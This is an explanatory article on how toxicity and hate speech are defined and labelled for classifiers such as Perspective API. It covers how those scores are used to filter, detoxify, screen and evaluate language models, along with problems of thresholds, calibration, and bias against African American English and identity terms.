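# How toxicity is defined for classifiers, and what detoxification does to language models

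## What are toxicity classifiers and detoxification?

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how rude, abusive or hateful people are likely to find a piece of text. News sites and forums use these classifiers to sort reader comments, and companies and researchers also apply them to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Detoxification is any method that makes a language model produce less text that a classifier scores as toxic. By that definition, a method succeeds if it lowers the score, but whether it also reduces harm depends on what the classifier counts as toxic. People decided that when they wrote a definition of toxicity and applied it to a particular set of texts.

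Toxicity has no single definition, and what counts as toxic depends on the guideline or tool being used. The best-known definition comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The service will stop working after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hate speech is a narrower category that covers attacks on people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Calling a columnist a pompous idiot is probably toxic by Perspective's definition but not hate speech.

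### From a definition to a decision

To make a classifier, developers first collect texts, usually from one or a few websites. They then hire annotators to read and label each text, following annotation guidelines, which are written instructions on what to count as toxic. Several annotators may label the same comment and disagree, so the developers have to combine their answers into one label. If six out of ten annotators call a comment toxic, its label could be "toxic", by majority vote, or 0.6.

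During training, the model predicts the label for a text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the prediction closer to the actual label. After many thousands of rounds, the model can score a text that no annotator has seen, typically between 0 and 1.

Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, describes the toxicity score as a measure of how similar a text is to comments that people have called toxic or likely to make them leave a discussion. That similarity doesn't establish that the text is harmful. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, points out that the scores don't correspond to how severe a comment is, so a comment scored 0.9 is not three times as bad as one scored 0.3. The scores also don't correspond to how many annotators would agree about a comment.

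Using a toxicity score to classify text requires a threshold, the value above which a text counts as toxic. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to software for running comment sections, gives a default threshold of 0.8 on Perspective's scale. A commenter whose draft scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores above 0.8, the software holds it for a human moderator. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), an experiment on detoxifying language models that also uses Perspective, counts anything above 50% as toxic. A comment that scores 0.6 would therefore be published under Coral's default but count as a failure in the experiment.

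Classifiers also differ in their training texts. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares seven classifiers, including two from Detoxify, a widely used open-source package. One was trained on the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles, and the other on a collection called Civil Comments. Another classifier, from a different group, was trained to detect offensive language in tweets. The usual threshold for the tweet classifier is 0.5. For the two Detoxify models, the paper uses 0.6, a value from an earlier study that applied it to Perspective, a different tool with a different scale. Some threshold is necessary, but its value is a choice, and values are often reused in settings far from the ones they were chosen for.

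### Two kinds of error

A classifier can mark harmless text as toxic (a false positive) or toxic text as harmless (a false negative). Suppose annotators label 1,000 comments and a classifier then sorts them. The counts below are invented.

| | Annotators said toxic | Annotators said harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 70 | 45 (false positives) |
| Classifier passes it | 30 (false negatives) | 855 |

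The classifier misses 30 of the 100 toxic comments and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 5%. Because harmless comments are so much more common, those 45 make up nearly two in five of the 115 flags. Raising the threshold would reduce false positives but add false negatives, and lowering it would do the reverse. Conversation AI advises against using Perspective for automated moderation because the models make too many errors. It suggests uses such as helping human moderators decide what to review first.

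An overall error rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 100 of the 900 harmless comments come from one community, and 20 of the 45 false positives are among them. That community's false positive rate is 20%, while the rate for everyone else is about 3% and the overall rate is still 5%. False positives of this sort are usually called over-flagging, and false negatives that leave people exposed to abuse are called under-protection. The same group can suffer both. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective flags the speech of marginalised groups too often and also misses hatred directed at them.

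In the table, the annotators' labels count as correct. If the annotators labeled a friendly remark toxic and the classifier does too, the remark is counted among the 70 successes, and testing against those labels can't reveal the mistake.

### Where the scores meet language models

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It writes by choosing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. According to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the field's standard textbook, developers first train a model to predict the next token across billions of tokens, mostly from the web, then train it further to follow instructions and to prefer some answers to others. Developers can use toxicity scores at four points.

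Filtering is the earliest detoxification step. A pretraining filter is a word list or classifier that removes text before the model trains on it. Developers also filter the smaller datasets used for later training, and *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit for preparing such data. The toolkit uses Detoxify to score each sample on six kinds of toxicity and takes the highest score. In the example settings, it keeps samples that score below 0.1, removes those above 0.5, and can send the rest to a language model for review. *CuratorKIT* recommends raising the lower threshold to 0.2 for clinical, legal or social science texts, because they discuss sensitive subjects without being toxic and too many would otherwise need review.

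Developers can also use the scores to change how the model generates text, which is detoxification in the narrow sense. They can retrain the model on examples that a classifier has sorted into toxic and nontoxic, or leave its weights unchanged and, as it generates text, lower the probability of words that tend to raise the score.

Screening happens while people are using the model. A classifier checks what the user types and what the model answers, and the service can block either. This classifier is now often a guard model, which is a language model that checks text against a list of harm categories or a written policy.

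The last use is grading, in which researchers give a model a set of prompts, score the answers, and report the share above a threshold. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* reports that share along with the single worst score and the average of the 50 worst. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) instead uses two guard models, each of which labels answers safe or unsafe and picks from 14 categories, including violence, self-harm and violations of privacy. An answer that politely gives away somebody's home address could therefore count as "toxic" in that experiment, even though its tone wouldn't make anyone leave a discussion.

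A single tool can do several of these jobs. Of the papers that Hartmann and colleagues sorted by use, 29 used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. If a developer filters training data with a classifier and then evaluates the finished model with the same one, the developer cannot tell from the score what the filter wrongly removed.

### Perplexity, or what detoxification costs

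A model that writes nothing at all has a toxicity of zero. Researchers therefore need some check that a detoxified model still works, and the common one is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a given text. Lower is better. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a page of documentation from a company that distributes open models, defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

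PPL = exp( −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N] )

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given the tokens before it.

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the natural logarithms of those probabilities are −0.693, −1.386 and −2.079. Their average is −1.386, and flipping the sign and taking the exponential gives a perplexity of 4. A model choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step would have the same perplexity. If detoxification leaves the first two probabilities unchanged but lowers the third to 1/64, about 0.016, that one change doubles the perplexity to 8.

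Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *N-gram Language Models* (2026) cautions that perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary of tokens, and that a better perplexity does not guarantee better performance on a real task. Perplexity also depends on the test text as much as on the model, so measuring it on encyclopedia articles shows only how well the model predicts encyclopedia articles. If detoxification has made the model worse at another kind of English, the test will detect this only if it includes that kind of English.

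### African American English, identity terms and reclaimed slurs

The kind of English that comes up most often in this research is African American English (AAE), also called African American Vernacular English or African American Language. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a rule-governed variety used by many, but not all, African Americans and by some other people. Researchers usually compare it with mainstream English, the variety typical of Wikipedia.

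Its grammar includes habitual "be", an uninflected "be" that marks something that happens regularly, and the dropped copula, where mainstream English would have "is" or "are". A sentence in APiCS Online's *Uses of the habitual marker*, a page in a linguistic atlas, has both: "She be telling people she eight." In mainstream English that would be "She is always telling people she is eight." The "be" shows that this is a habit of hers, which mainstream English needs an extra word such as "always" to express.

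Both features follow the grammatical rules of AAE. According to ORAAL's guide *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a speaker can drop "is" and "are", as in "He nice", but never "am". "I coming over" is wrong in AAE, just as "he the store go to" is wrong in mainstream English. The Linguistic Society of America, in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), called the variety "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejected descriptions of it as slang or broken English. Neither feature makes a sentence rude, yet Jurafsky and Martin list AAE as an example of harmless text that toxicity classifiers often flag by mistake.

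Words that name a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Black", cause a similar difficulty. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* describes an older test in which Perspective gave "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a score of 32%. With "French man" in place of "Black woman", the score was 3%. This is only one pair of sentences, and Jigsaw has retrained its models since. Both scores are also well below Coral's default threshold of 0.8. The gap matters more when the threshold is low, or when an identity term raises the score of an already irritable comment enough to cross it.

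A reclaimed slur is one that members of the group it targets use among themselves to express pride, affection or solidarity. "Queer" is a mild example. For a long time it was mainly an insult, but many people now use it to describe themselves, as in "So good to see all my queer friends tonight." Who is speaking, and to whom, distinguishes this use from the insult, but classifiers often lack both pieces of information. All seven classifiers in *"You" Is Not Toxic* receive only the text of a comment, without even the comment it replies to.

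### A definition away from home

Jigsaw wrote its definition of toxicity for comment sections. It intended the scores to give commenters feedback, help moderators review comments and let readers hide those they don't want to see. Asking whether a remark might drive someone out of the conversation makes sense for those purposes, and a moderator can overrule a bad score.

The definition has since spread to work on language models and their training data. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) still describes toxicity partly as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable speech that may make the other person withdraw from the conversation. But most of the text in a training corpus, which contains novels, court records and song lyrics, isn't conversation, and no moderator checks each decision a filter makes across billions of documents. A developer who uses a ready-made classifier for this work also adopts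 its definition of harm. If that definition wrongly covers a harmless way of speaking, the filter removes examples from which a model could have learned it, and a model that learns it anyway gets a worse toxicity score for using it.

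## What do different definitions count as toxic or hateful?

Definitions of toxicity and hate speech differ mainly in what they require. A text may have to repel its reader, attack a certain kind of target, express a certain intention or contain certain words. Four invented sentences show how much depends on the choice:

- An insult to an individual: "Dave, you're an idiot."
- A polite claim that a group is inferior: "With respect, Welsh people are simply less intelligent than the English."
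- Friendly profanity: "You were f***ing brilliant tonight!"
- A quoted slur in a news report: "The councillor resigned after calling a neighbour a [racial slur]."

Published definitions agree about only one of these sentences, the claim about Welsh people.

### Toxicity as a reader's reaction

Perspective's definition of toxicity depends on whether a comment is likely to make someone leave the discussion. It doesn't require a target, hostile intent or any particular word. A clumsy remark can therefore be toxic even if its writer meant well, and a swear word isn't toxic if it bothers nobody.

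Jigsaw says it prefers "toxicity" to "abuse" or "hate speech" because annotators agree more easily on what is toxic and because the word covers many kinds of unpleasant comment. Agreement matters because a classifier can't learn much from labels that change with each annotator.

Perspective API also offers developers narrower, separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and identity attacks. An identity attack is a hateful or negative comment that targets someone because of their identity, which is close to the usual meaning of hate speech.

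The main definition's weak point is the word "someone". Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Use of the Words Health and Toxicity in Content Moderation* reports the objection that people interpret the definition according to their own values. The definition also covers "unreasonable" comments, a word especially open to interpretation because people tend to find claims they disagree with unreasonable.

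### Hate speech as an attack on a group

Definitions of hate speech depend more on whom the text targets than on how readers react. *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016) lists eleven criteria, and a tweet has to meet only one to count as hate speech. A tweet qualifies if it uses a sexist or racial slur, or if it attacks, negatively stereotypes or tries to silence a minority. It also qualifies if it criticises a minority without a well-founded argument, attacks a straw man, or spreads unfounded claims about a minority. Three more criteria cover tweets that promote hate speech or violent crime, defend xenophobia or sexism, or support a hashtag such as #BanIslam. The last covers ambiguous tweets on these topics from accounts with offensive names.

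Waseem and Hovy derived part of the list from an essay on white privilege by reversing the advantages it describes, such as being heard and feeling safe. The list therefore covers silencing a minority as well as insulting one. Most of the criteria require a minority as the target, but the first requires only a slur. Others require annotators to judge an argument, such as whether criticism of a minority is well founded or hateful.

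Even with eleven criteria, annotators can disagree about what to label. Waseem and Hovy labelled 16,914 tweets and asked an outside annotator to review their work, and 85% of the disagreements were about sexism. For example, they labelled as sexist a tweet that called some lemon tarts on the Australian television show *My Kitchen Rules* "just horrible", but the reviewer disagreed. The criteria don't settle whether insulting a woman's baking is sexist.

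Many other definitions replace "minority" with a list of protected characteristics, but the lists differ. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) compares 20 definitions from research, official documents, social media companies and chatbots. YouTube's list includes veterans and Facebook's doesn't, so "All veterans are vermin" is hate speech under YouTube's definition but not under Facebook's. One research definition includes political opinion.

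Because such lists vary with law and culture, Melis and colleagues advise against making them the core of a definition. They suggest instead describing the attack as one that expresses malevolent intentions and is motivated by an inherent characteristic the attacker attributes to a group. They classify an attack without that motive as offensive language.

### Separating hate from bad language

Slurs and swear words are an unreliable guide to hatred. *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (2019) gives three tweets as examples. One accuses immigrants of harming society without a direct insult, another uses a slur to insult a Hispanic person, and the third contains slurs but is a personal account. A word list would flag the personal account but miss the accusation against immigrants.

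Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, tried to solve this problem with three labels: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither. They define hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that is intended to be derogatory, to humiliate or to insult its members. Both parts of the definition require a target group, and the second also requires intent. Neither requires particular words, and they told annotators that even a very offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hate speech.

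Intention is hard to establish from a single tweet. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* notes that platforms often consider the author's intention in their policies, but detection models typically do little to capture it.

Davidson and colleagues collected tweets containing words that internet users had listed as hate speech. Annotators labelled only 5% of the 24,802 tweets as hate speech and 76% as offensive. They tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive, a distinction that isn't in the written definition. A tweet containing a sexist slur is hate speech by Waseem and Hovy's first criterion but would probably be labelled "offensive" in this dataset.

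A year later, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, tested which labels annotators could tell apart. They began with seven: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying, spam and normal. Annotators had to confirm that they had read a definition of each. Offensive language is defined as requiring an insult aimed at a person or group, while abusive language is any rude or hurtful language with profanity that can demean someone or something or "show intense emotion", even without a target. The definition of hate speech closely follows Davidson and colleagues' wording but adds a list of attributes, such as race, religion and disability.

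Founta and colleagues first had five annotators label each of 300 tweets. They then gave the 88 tweets that annotators had marked as inappropriate to between 10 and 20 people each, and most of the apparent agreement disappeared. Annotators kept mixing up "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive", so the researchers merged the three. They tried each word as the name of the merged category, got similar results and kept "abusive". They dropped cyberbullying because annotators rarely chose it and because it normally involves repetition, which a single tweet can't show.

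The merger left four labels: abusive, hateful, normal and spam. At least four of the five annotators then chose the same label for nearly 70% of the original 300 tweets. In the final set of 80,000 tweets, 11% of the judgements were "abusive" and 7.5% were "hateful". The merger made the labels more consistent, but they no longer distinguished swearing at someone from merely swearing. Both this dataset and Davidson and colleagues' dataset were biased against African American English.

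### Four sentences under five definitions

*Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) combines several of these approaches, defining toxicity as hate speech, abusive language or sexual harassment. Its guidelines include examples of each, from "Turkish people are selfish" (a negative stereotype) to "You always suck" (a psychological threat). Under this definition, hate speech must have a target, but abusive language can be aggressive swearing at nobody in particular.

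The table applies each definition as literally as possible. Annotators might decide some of these cases differently, and Perspective's labels have departed from its definition.

| Definition | Insult to Dave | Claim about Welsh people | Friendly profanity | Slur in a news report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Toxic | Toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| Waseem and Hovy | Not hate speech: no minority | Hate speech: negative stereotype | Not hate speech | Hate speech, if quoting a slur counts as using it |
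| Davidson and colleagues | Offensive | Hate speech | Offensive or neither | Offensive or neither |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive | Hateful | Abusive, if profanity and strong emotion are enough | Normal |
| Atil and colleagues | Toxic | Toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |

The claim about Welsh people is the only sentence that every definition covers, and it contains no rude words. Classifiers can easily miss sentences like it. Davidson and colleagues trained a simple model on word patterns in their dataset of tweets, and it misclassified almost 40% of the hate speech. The hateful tweets it labelled "neither" tended to contain no slurs or curses.

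Whether friendly profanity and quoted slurs count as toxic depends on how a definition handles context. Atil and colleagues give "you are f***ing beautiful" as an example of swearing that may not be toxic. They also tell annotators to label a text non-toxic if it can easily be read as harmless, and a rule like this for doubtful cases can affect labels as much as the definition itself. Under the same rule, a news report that quotes a slur would be non-toxic, although the guidelines don't mention journalism.

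Atil and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with their own labels on 982 texts, about 47% of them toxic. Even at a threshold of 0.20, which worked best on a separate sample, Perspective matched only half of the labels. A model trained on TRuST's labels matched 79%. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, but part may also arise because Perspective was trained on comments written by people, while GPT-3, an older language model, wrote about 40% of the test texts.

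### The same name in different datasets

Two datasets may both have a category called "hate speech" but use different definitions of it, which is a problem for anyone combining them. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, examined whether the categories in six English datasets match. The datasets included those of Waseem and Hovy and of Davidson and colleagues, and a large collection of Wikipedia comments from Perspective's developers.

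They used FastText, a program that represents words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. They averaged the lists for the words in each message, then averaged the results for the messages in each category. The closer two categories' averages are, the more similar their language.

The hate speech in Davidson and colleagues' data was closest to "identity hate" in the Wikipedia comments and to hate speech in a dataset of tweets about immigrants and women, but Waseem and Hovy's hate speech wasn't among its five nearest categories. Waseem and Hovy's "sexism" was closer to the general "toxic" category from Wikipedia than to "misogyny" in another Twitter dataset. "Toxicity" and "aggression", which are both umbrella terms, were not close to each other.

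Categories can also be inconsistent within a single dataset. In the Wikipedia data, insults, threats and obscenity are supposed to be kinds of toxicity, but Fortuna and colleagues found 301 comments labeled "insult" and 22 labeled "threat" that were not labeled "toxic".

They then ran Perspective on the datasets and measured its F1, which combines the share of bad texts that a classifier flags with the share of its flags that are correct. For hate speech, F1 was highest on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, lower on the tweets about immigrants and women, and lower still on the Wikipedia comments, even though those comments came from the team that built Perspective.

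Fortuna and colleagues conclude that most of the public datasets are incompatible because they use different definitions for equivalent concepts. The distances alone can't show that definitions are the cause, since the datasets also contain different texts. For example, Waseem and Hovy's "racism" was the most uniform category, which Fortuna and colleagues take as a sign that it is well defined. But all 1,972 racist tweets in that dataset came from just nine accounts, and many were about Islam or Judaism. Tweets from nine people repeating themselves would look uniform under almost any definition. For anyone who wants to pool datasets, a shared category name is no evidence that the texts are alike, whatever the cause of the incompatibility.

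### Changing the definition in a prompt

A cleaner test keeps the texts the same and changes only the definition. A developer can do this with a language model by putting a definition in the prompt and asking for a label, much as some services now give a guard model a written policy.

Melis and colleagues broke their 20 definitions into 14 elements, such as the target, a list of protected characteristics, possible consequences and exceptions. They recombined most of these into new definitions with standard wording, so that the definitions would differ only in their elements. Then they tested three small open models: Llama-3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Flan-T5-XL.

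Each model labelled 3,901 texts from each of three datasets as hate speech or not. HateCheck consists of short artificial sentences that test for particular kinds of mistake. *Learning from the Worst* consists of deliberately difficult examples, and *Measuring Hate Speech* contains real social media posts. About 68% of the texts in each sample were hateful. The score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts, on a scale of 0 to 100.

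The HateCheck results show how differently the models responded. In the last two rows, the prompt contains a basic definition, a list of protected characteristics and one extra sentence. In one row, that sentence is an exception stating that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech. In the other, it states that hate speech can be implicit, for example through irony or stereotypes.

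| Definition in the prompt | Llama-3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 79 | 72 |
| HateCheck's own definition | 77 | 75 | 76 |
| Basic definition, list and exception | 80 | 76 | 75 |
| Basic definition, list and implicit hate | 77 | 81 | 76 |

Llama-3 did best with no definition, though it may have seen HateCheck during training. Flan-T5 improved with any definition, and Mistral improved only with certain additions. Models rarely did best with the dataset's own definition. On the difficult examples, Mistral's score ranged from 53 to 62 depending on the definition.

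The wording of a definition can shift a model's mistakes from missing hateful texts to flagging harmless ones. With the sentence about implicit hate in the prompt, Mistral got 16% of the indirectly phrased hateful texts wrong, compared with 27% when the prompt had the exception instead. But it also wrongly flagged 28% of the harmless texts that resemble hate speech, compared with 23% with the exception. The effect on Llama-3 was larger, with the share of those harmless texts it wrongly flagged rising from 48% without a definition to 67% with the sentence about implicit hate.

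No definition stopped the models from misclassifying quoted hate speech. HateCheck includes sentences that quote a hateful statement to condemn it, such as one that calls a person a bigot for saying "I hate gay people". Averaged over all the definitions, Llama-3 got 94% of these wrong, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. Models that make this mistake would probably also misclassify the news report about the councillor.

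Some of the differences between scores don't come from what the definitions mean. The *Measuring Hate Speech* dataset's own definition contains the same elements as the basic definition, yet Llama-3 scored 74 with one and 71 with the other. Flan-T5 gave the same answer in all three runs for only about three quarters of the HateCheck sentences, so its small gains deserve less weight. The experiment shows that a definition can change a model's labels, but it gives little evidence of how large the effect would be today, because all three models are old and far weaker than current ones.

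### A broad definition or a narrow one?

One argument for a broad definition of toxicity is that an insult can drive someone out of a discussion even if it doesn't mention their race or religion. A definition limited to attacks on groups would not cover such an insult. Jigsaw adds that toxicity silences marginalised people most, so even a rule against general rudeness may especially protect them. This is a strong argument for someone who runs a comment section and mainly wants people to stay and talk.

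Davidson and colleagues argue for a narrow definition of hate speech. Mixing hate speech with offensive language labels many people as hate speakers when they are only swearing or quoting song lyrics, and it makes serious attacks harder to find. The label can also have legal weight, since countries such as Britain, Canada and France have laws against hate speech. If their hate speech and offensive language categories were combined, only about one in sixteen of the flagged tweets would be hate speech.

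That ratio partly reflects how they found the tweets, by searching for words that many people use without hatred. Founta and colleagues drew most of their tweets at random, and their annotators chose "abusive" only about one and a half times as often as "hateful". Even so, a label combining the two would have applied mostly to tweets that were not hate speech.

Narrow categories are harder to apply consistently, as the confusion between "offensive" and "abusive" showed. But Founta and colleagues could keep hate speech separate because its definition names the protected groups. Fortuna and colleagues recommend arranging labels in a hierarchy, with specific categories under general ones. Developers can then merge the specific labels if they want a broad measure, but they can't use a single toxicity label to separate an insult to Dave from a claim that Welsh people are inferior.

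## How did Perspective API turn a definition into a score?

Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017. Jigsaw's Conversation AI group had earlier met women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, and concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations. The definition of toxicity reflects this concern, since it depends on whether a comment would make someone leave. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project from that meeting to a working service, drawing on interviews, developer documents and published code.

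### What the annotators had to decide

The main toxicity model was trained on a collection that included comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers on Crowdflower, a site that pays people for small online tasks, rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Perspective API's home page instead described a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". At least ten workers rated each comment, after a trial on examples with known answers. They saw each comment without the one it replied to. According to *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021), the first model was trained on 100,000 comments with ten ratings each and reportedly matched the combined accuracy of three annotators.

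Jigsaw also trained a separate set of models on 16 million comments that the New York Times shared, along with its moderators' decisions. The newspaper was reviewing about 11,000 comments a day by hand and could allow comments on only about a tenth of its articles, according to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, the post that announced the service. One of the models predicts whether a Times moderator would reject a comment. This differs from predicting toxicity because the moderators also rejected comments that were incoherent or lacked substance.

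### How "and" became "or"

Perspective's public definition requires a comment to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave a discussion. The instructions to annotators list the same kinds of rudeness but add "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that this turns two requirements into alternatives. An annotator could call a comment toxic because it was rude, even if nobody would leave over it, or because it might make people leave, even if it wasn't rude.

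"You were f***ing brilliant tonight!" isn't toxic by the public definition, but an annotator who finds swearing rude could label it toxic under the instructions. An annotator could also give that label to a polite but very graphic description of an operation, posted under a recipe. The instructions also lower the threshold from "likely" to "somewhat likely". Hartmann and colleagues compare only the wordings, so it's unclear how many labels the difference changed. But it can only have widened the category, and a developer who reads the public definition would expect a narrower one.

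Annotators had to guess whether a comment would make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, and a study in which toxic conversations on Twitter drew more replies. They conclude that the same remark can repel one reader and engage another. This doesn't refute Jigsaw's original concern, since a quarrel can hold an audience while the person it targets stops taking part. In a Pew survey that Jigsaw cited, 27% of American internet users said they had chosen not to post something after seeing someone else harassed.

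### From ten answers to one number

Jigsaw's later documentation describes a simpler procedure than the four-point scale. Between three and ten people mark whether a comment is toxic, and the label is the share who said yes. This description comes from a copy of the documentation in ModsysML's *Google*, a guide for users of a moderation tool.

Pooling answers this way discards how bad each person thought the comment was. A remark that all ten people find mildly rude and mark as toxic gets a label of 1.0, while one that five people find vile gets 0.5 if the other five miss the insult. Jigsaw trained a separate "severe toxicity" model on the "very toxic" ratings, but many researchers used only the main score.

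The model then predicts these labels from the text. In the version that Rieder and Skop describe, the software turns each word into a list of numbers, called a word embedding, much as FastText does. A neural network learns from these sequences which words and combinations tend to appear in comments with high labels. "Idiot" and "moron" have similar embeddings, so examples of one help the network score the other. It can learn unintended associations in the same way, such as between toxicity and the names of groups that are often abused.

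The service never took context into account. According to its documentation, filling in the field for the article or comment being discussed would not change the score. Hartmann and colleagues also report that the system scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from the published documentation. That is long enough for most comments, but it might cover only the first paragraph of a web page in a training corpus.

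For languages with few labelled comments, Jigsaw machine-translated English comments and kept their labels. By the end the service covered 18 languages, but the scores were not always comparable between them. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and their English translations. The median was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. On average, a fixed moderation threshold would have caught four times as many of the tweets in German as in English. Translation can soften an insult, but they also found that German Wikipedia summaries scored higher, and that a handful of exact values accounted for more than a tenth of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries. A fault in the model seems a better explanation for the higher German scores than ruder writing by German speakers.

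### What does a score of 0.7 mean?

Jigsaw describes the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. In its documentation, it goes further and says a score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic. This fits how Jigsaw made the labels. If the model perfectly predicted the share of annotators who call a comment toxic, a score of 0.7 would mean that seven in ten would call it toxic.

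Hartmann and colleagues object that the published scores went through another step. Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, and hardly any real collection looks like that. The effect can be large. Suppose 70% of the comments that score 0.7 in the balanced dataset are toxic, and a developer then uses the tool on a forum where the overall share of toxic comments is *b*. If toxic and harmless comments otherwise look the same in both places, the chance that a comment with score *s* is toxic is:

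P(toxic) = (b × s) / [b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − s)]

If one comment in ten is toxic, *b* is 0.1, and a comment that scores 0.7 has a 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27) chance of being toxic, or about 21%. At a score of 0.9, the chance is exactly 50%. At 0.5, it is 10%, the same as for a comment picked at random.

In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) found a gap of about this size in real tweets. They collected tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election and sampled 1,000 evenly across Perspective's scale. Five trained annotators labelled each tweet using Perspective's public definition. At a score of about 0.7, the estimated probability that most annotators would call a tweet toxic was only about 0.2. The close match with the invented forum is partly luck, since the true share of toxic tweets in the election data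 is unknown.

The annotators also disagreed with each other. One marked 12 of the 1,000 tweets as toxic, while another marked 103. All five were under 31 and university educated, and they may have been harder to offend than Jigsaw's crowd workers. Still, even the strictest annotator called tweets toxic much less often than the scores implied.

Perspective was much better at ranking the tweets by toxicity. When one tweet that the majority called toxic was compared with one that the majority didn't, the toxic tweet had the higher score about 90% of the time. The scores are therefore useful to a moderator who wants to start with the worst comments, but they're less reliable for estimating what percentage of a forum, or of a language model's output, is toxic.

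### Choosing a threshold

Anyone using such a percentage also has to choose a threshold, and Jigsaw recommended different thresholds for different uses. It suggested that social scientists studying harassment try 0.7 or 0.9. For researchers filtering data for machine learning, it recommended 0.9 or 0.95, because lower thresholds "increase the potential for bias". A site with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and review the rest.

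The thresholds researchers used varied more than the recommended ones. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* used 0.531, which its researchers chose by comparing scores with human labels on their own tweets. For *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022), researchers tried every threshold for each of Perspective's scores against 16,000 labelled Reddit comments. They wanted at least three quarters of the flagged comments to be ones people had labelled toxic. Only the severe toxicity score met that standard, at a threshold of 0.9. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), the best threshold for pooled ratings ranged from 0.18 to 0.49, but for about a fifth of the participants it was zero, which means flagging every comment.

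The choice of threshold can change a finding drastically when there is little data. Vidgen and colleagues counted the toxic tweets sent to Ivan Lewis, a candidate who received about 3,700 tweets. They found two with a threshold of 0.8 and ten with 0.7, and the threshold also changed when the abuse seemed to happen. For Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets, a threshold of 0.8 showed much the same pattern over time as recalibrated scores. A researcher can avoid some of this problem by labelling a sample from the new source and adjusting the scores to fit, as Vidgen and colleagues did, but that makes a ready-made tool much less convenient.

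### How it became the standard

Convenience was a major reason people adopted Perspective. It was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and needed no preparation of the text. It also arrived when companies and researchers were looking for ways to detect abuse at scale, and in 2017 Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. Its association with Google, Wikipedia and The New York Times gave it credibility. By 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*.

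After that, its popularity was a reason to use it. A researcher who wanted to compare a new result with earlier ones needed the same scores. Hartmann and colleagues found most of the 241 papers in their review by searching three academic databases, and sorted them all by type of use:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a classifier to test or compare with others | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
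| To measure toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| To filter training data | 29 |
| As the subject of a critique | 18 |

One researcher sorted the papers by type of use, and a language model used as a check gave the same answer about 80% of the time. The exact counts are therefore open to some dispute, but the broad pattern is clear enough. In 140 of the papers, researchers used Perspective to make measurements or to choose what went into the data. In the 83 papers that tested Perspective, researchers often compared its scores with labels for hate speech or offensive language, and a good match with those labels is weak evidence that it measured toxicity.

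Some of this popularity was deserved. Hartmann and colleagues cite a comparison on real tweets in which Perspective detected hate speech poorly but still beat the academic models, so a researcher in 2020 would not obviously have done better with another tool.

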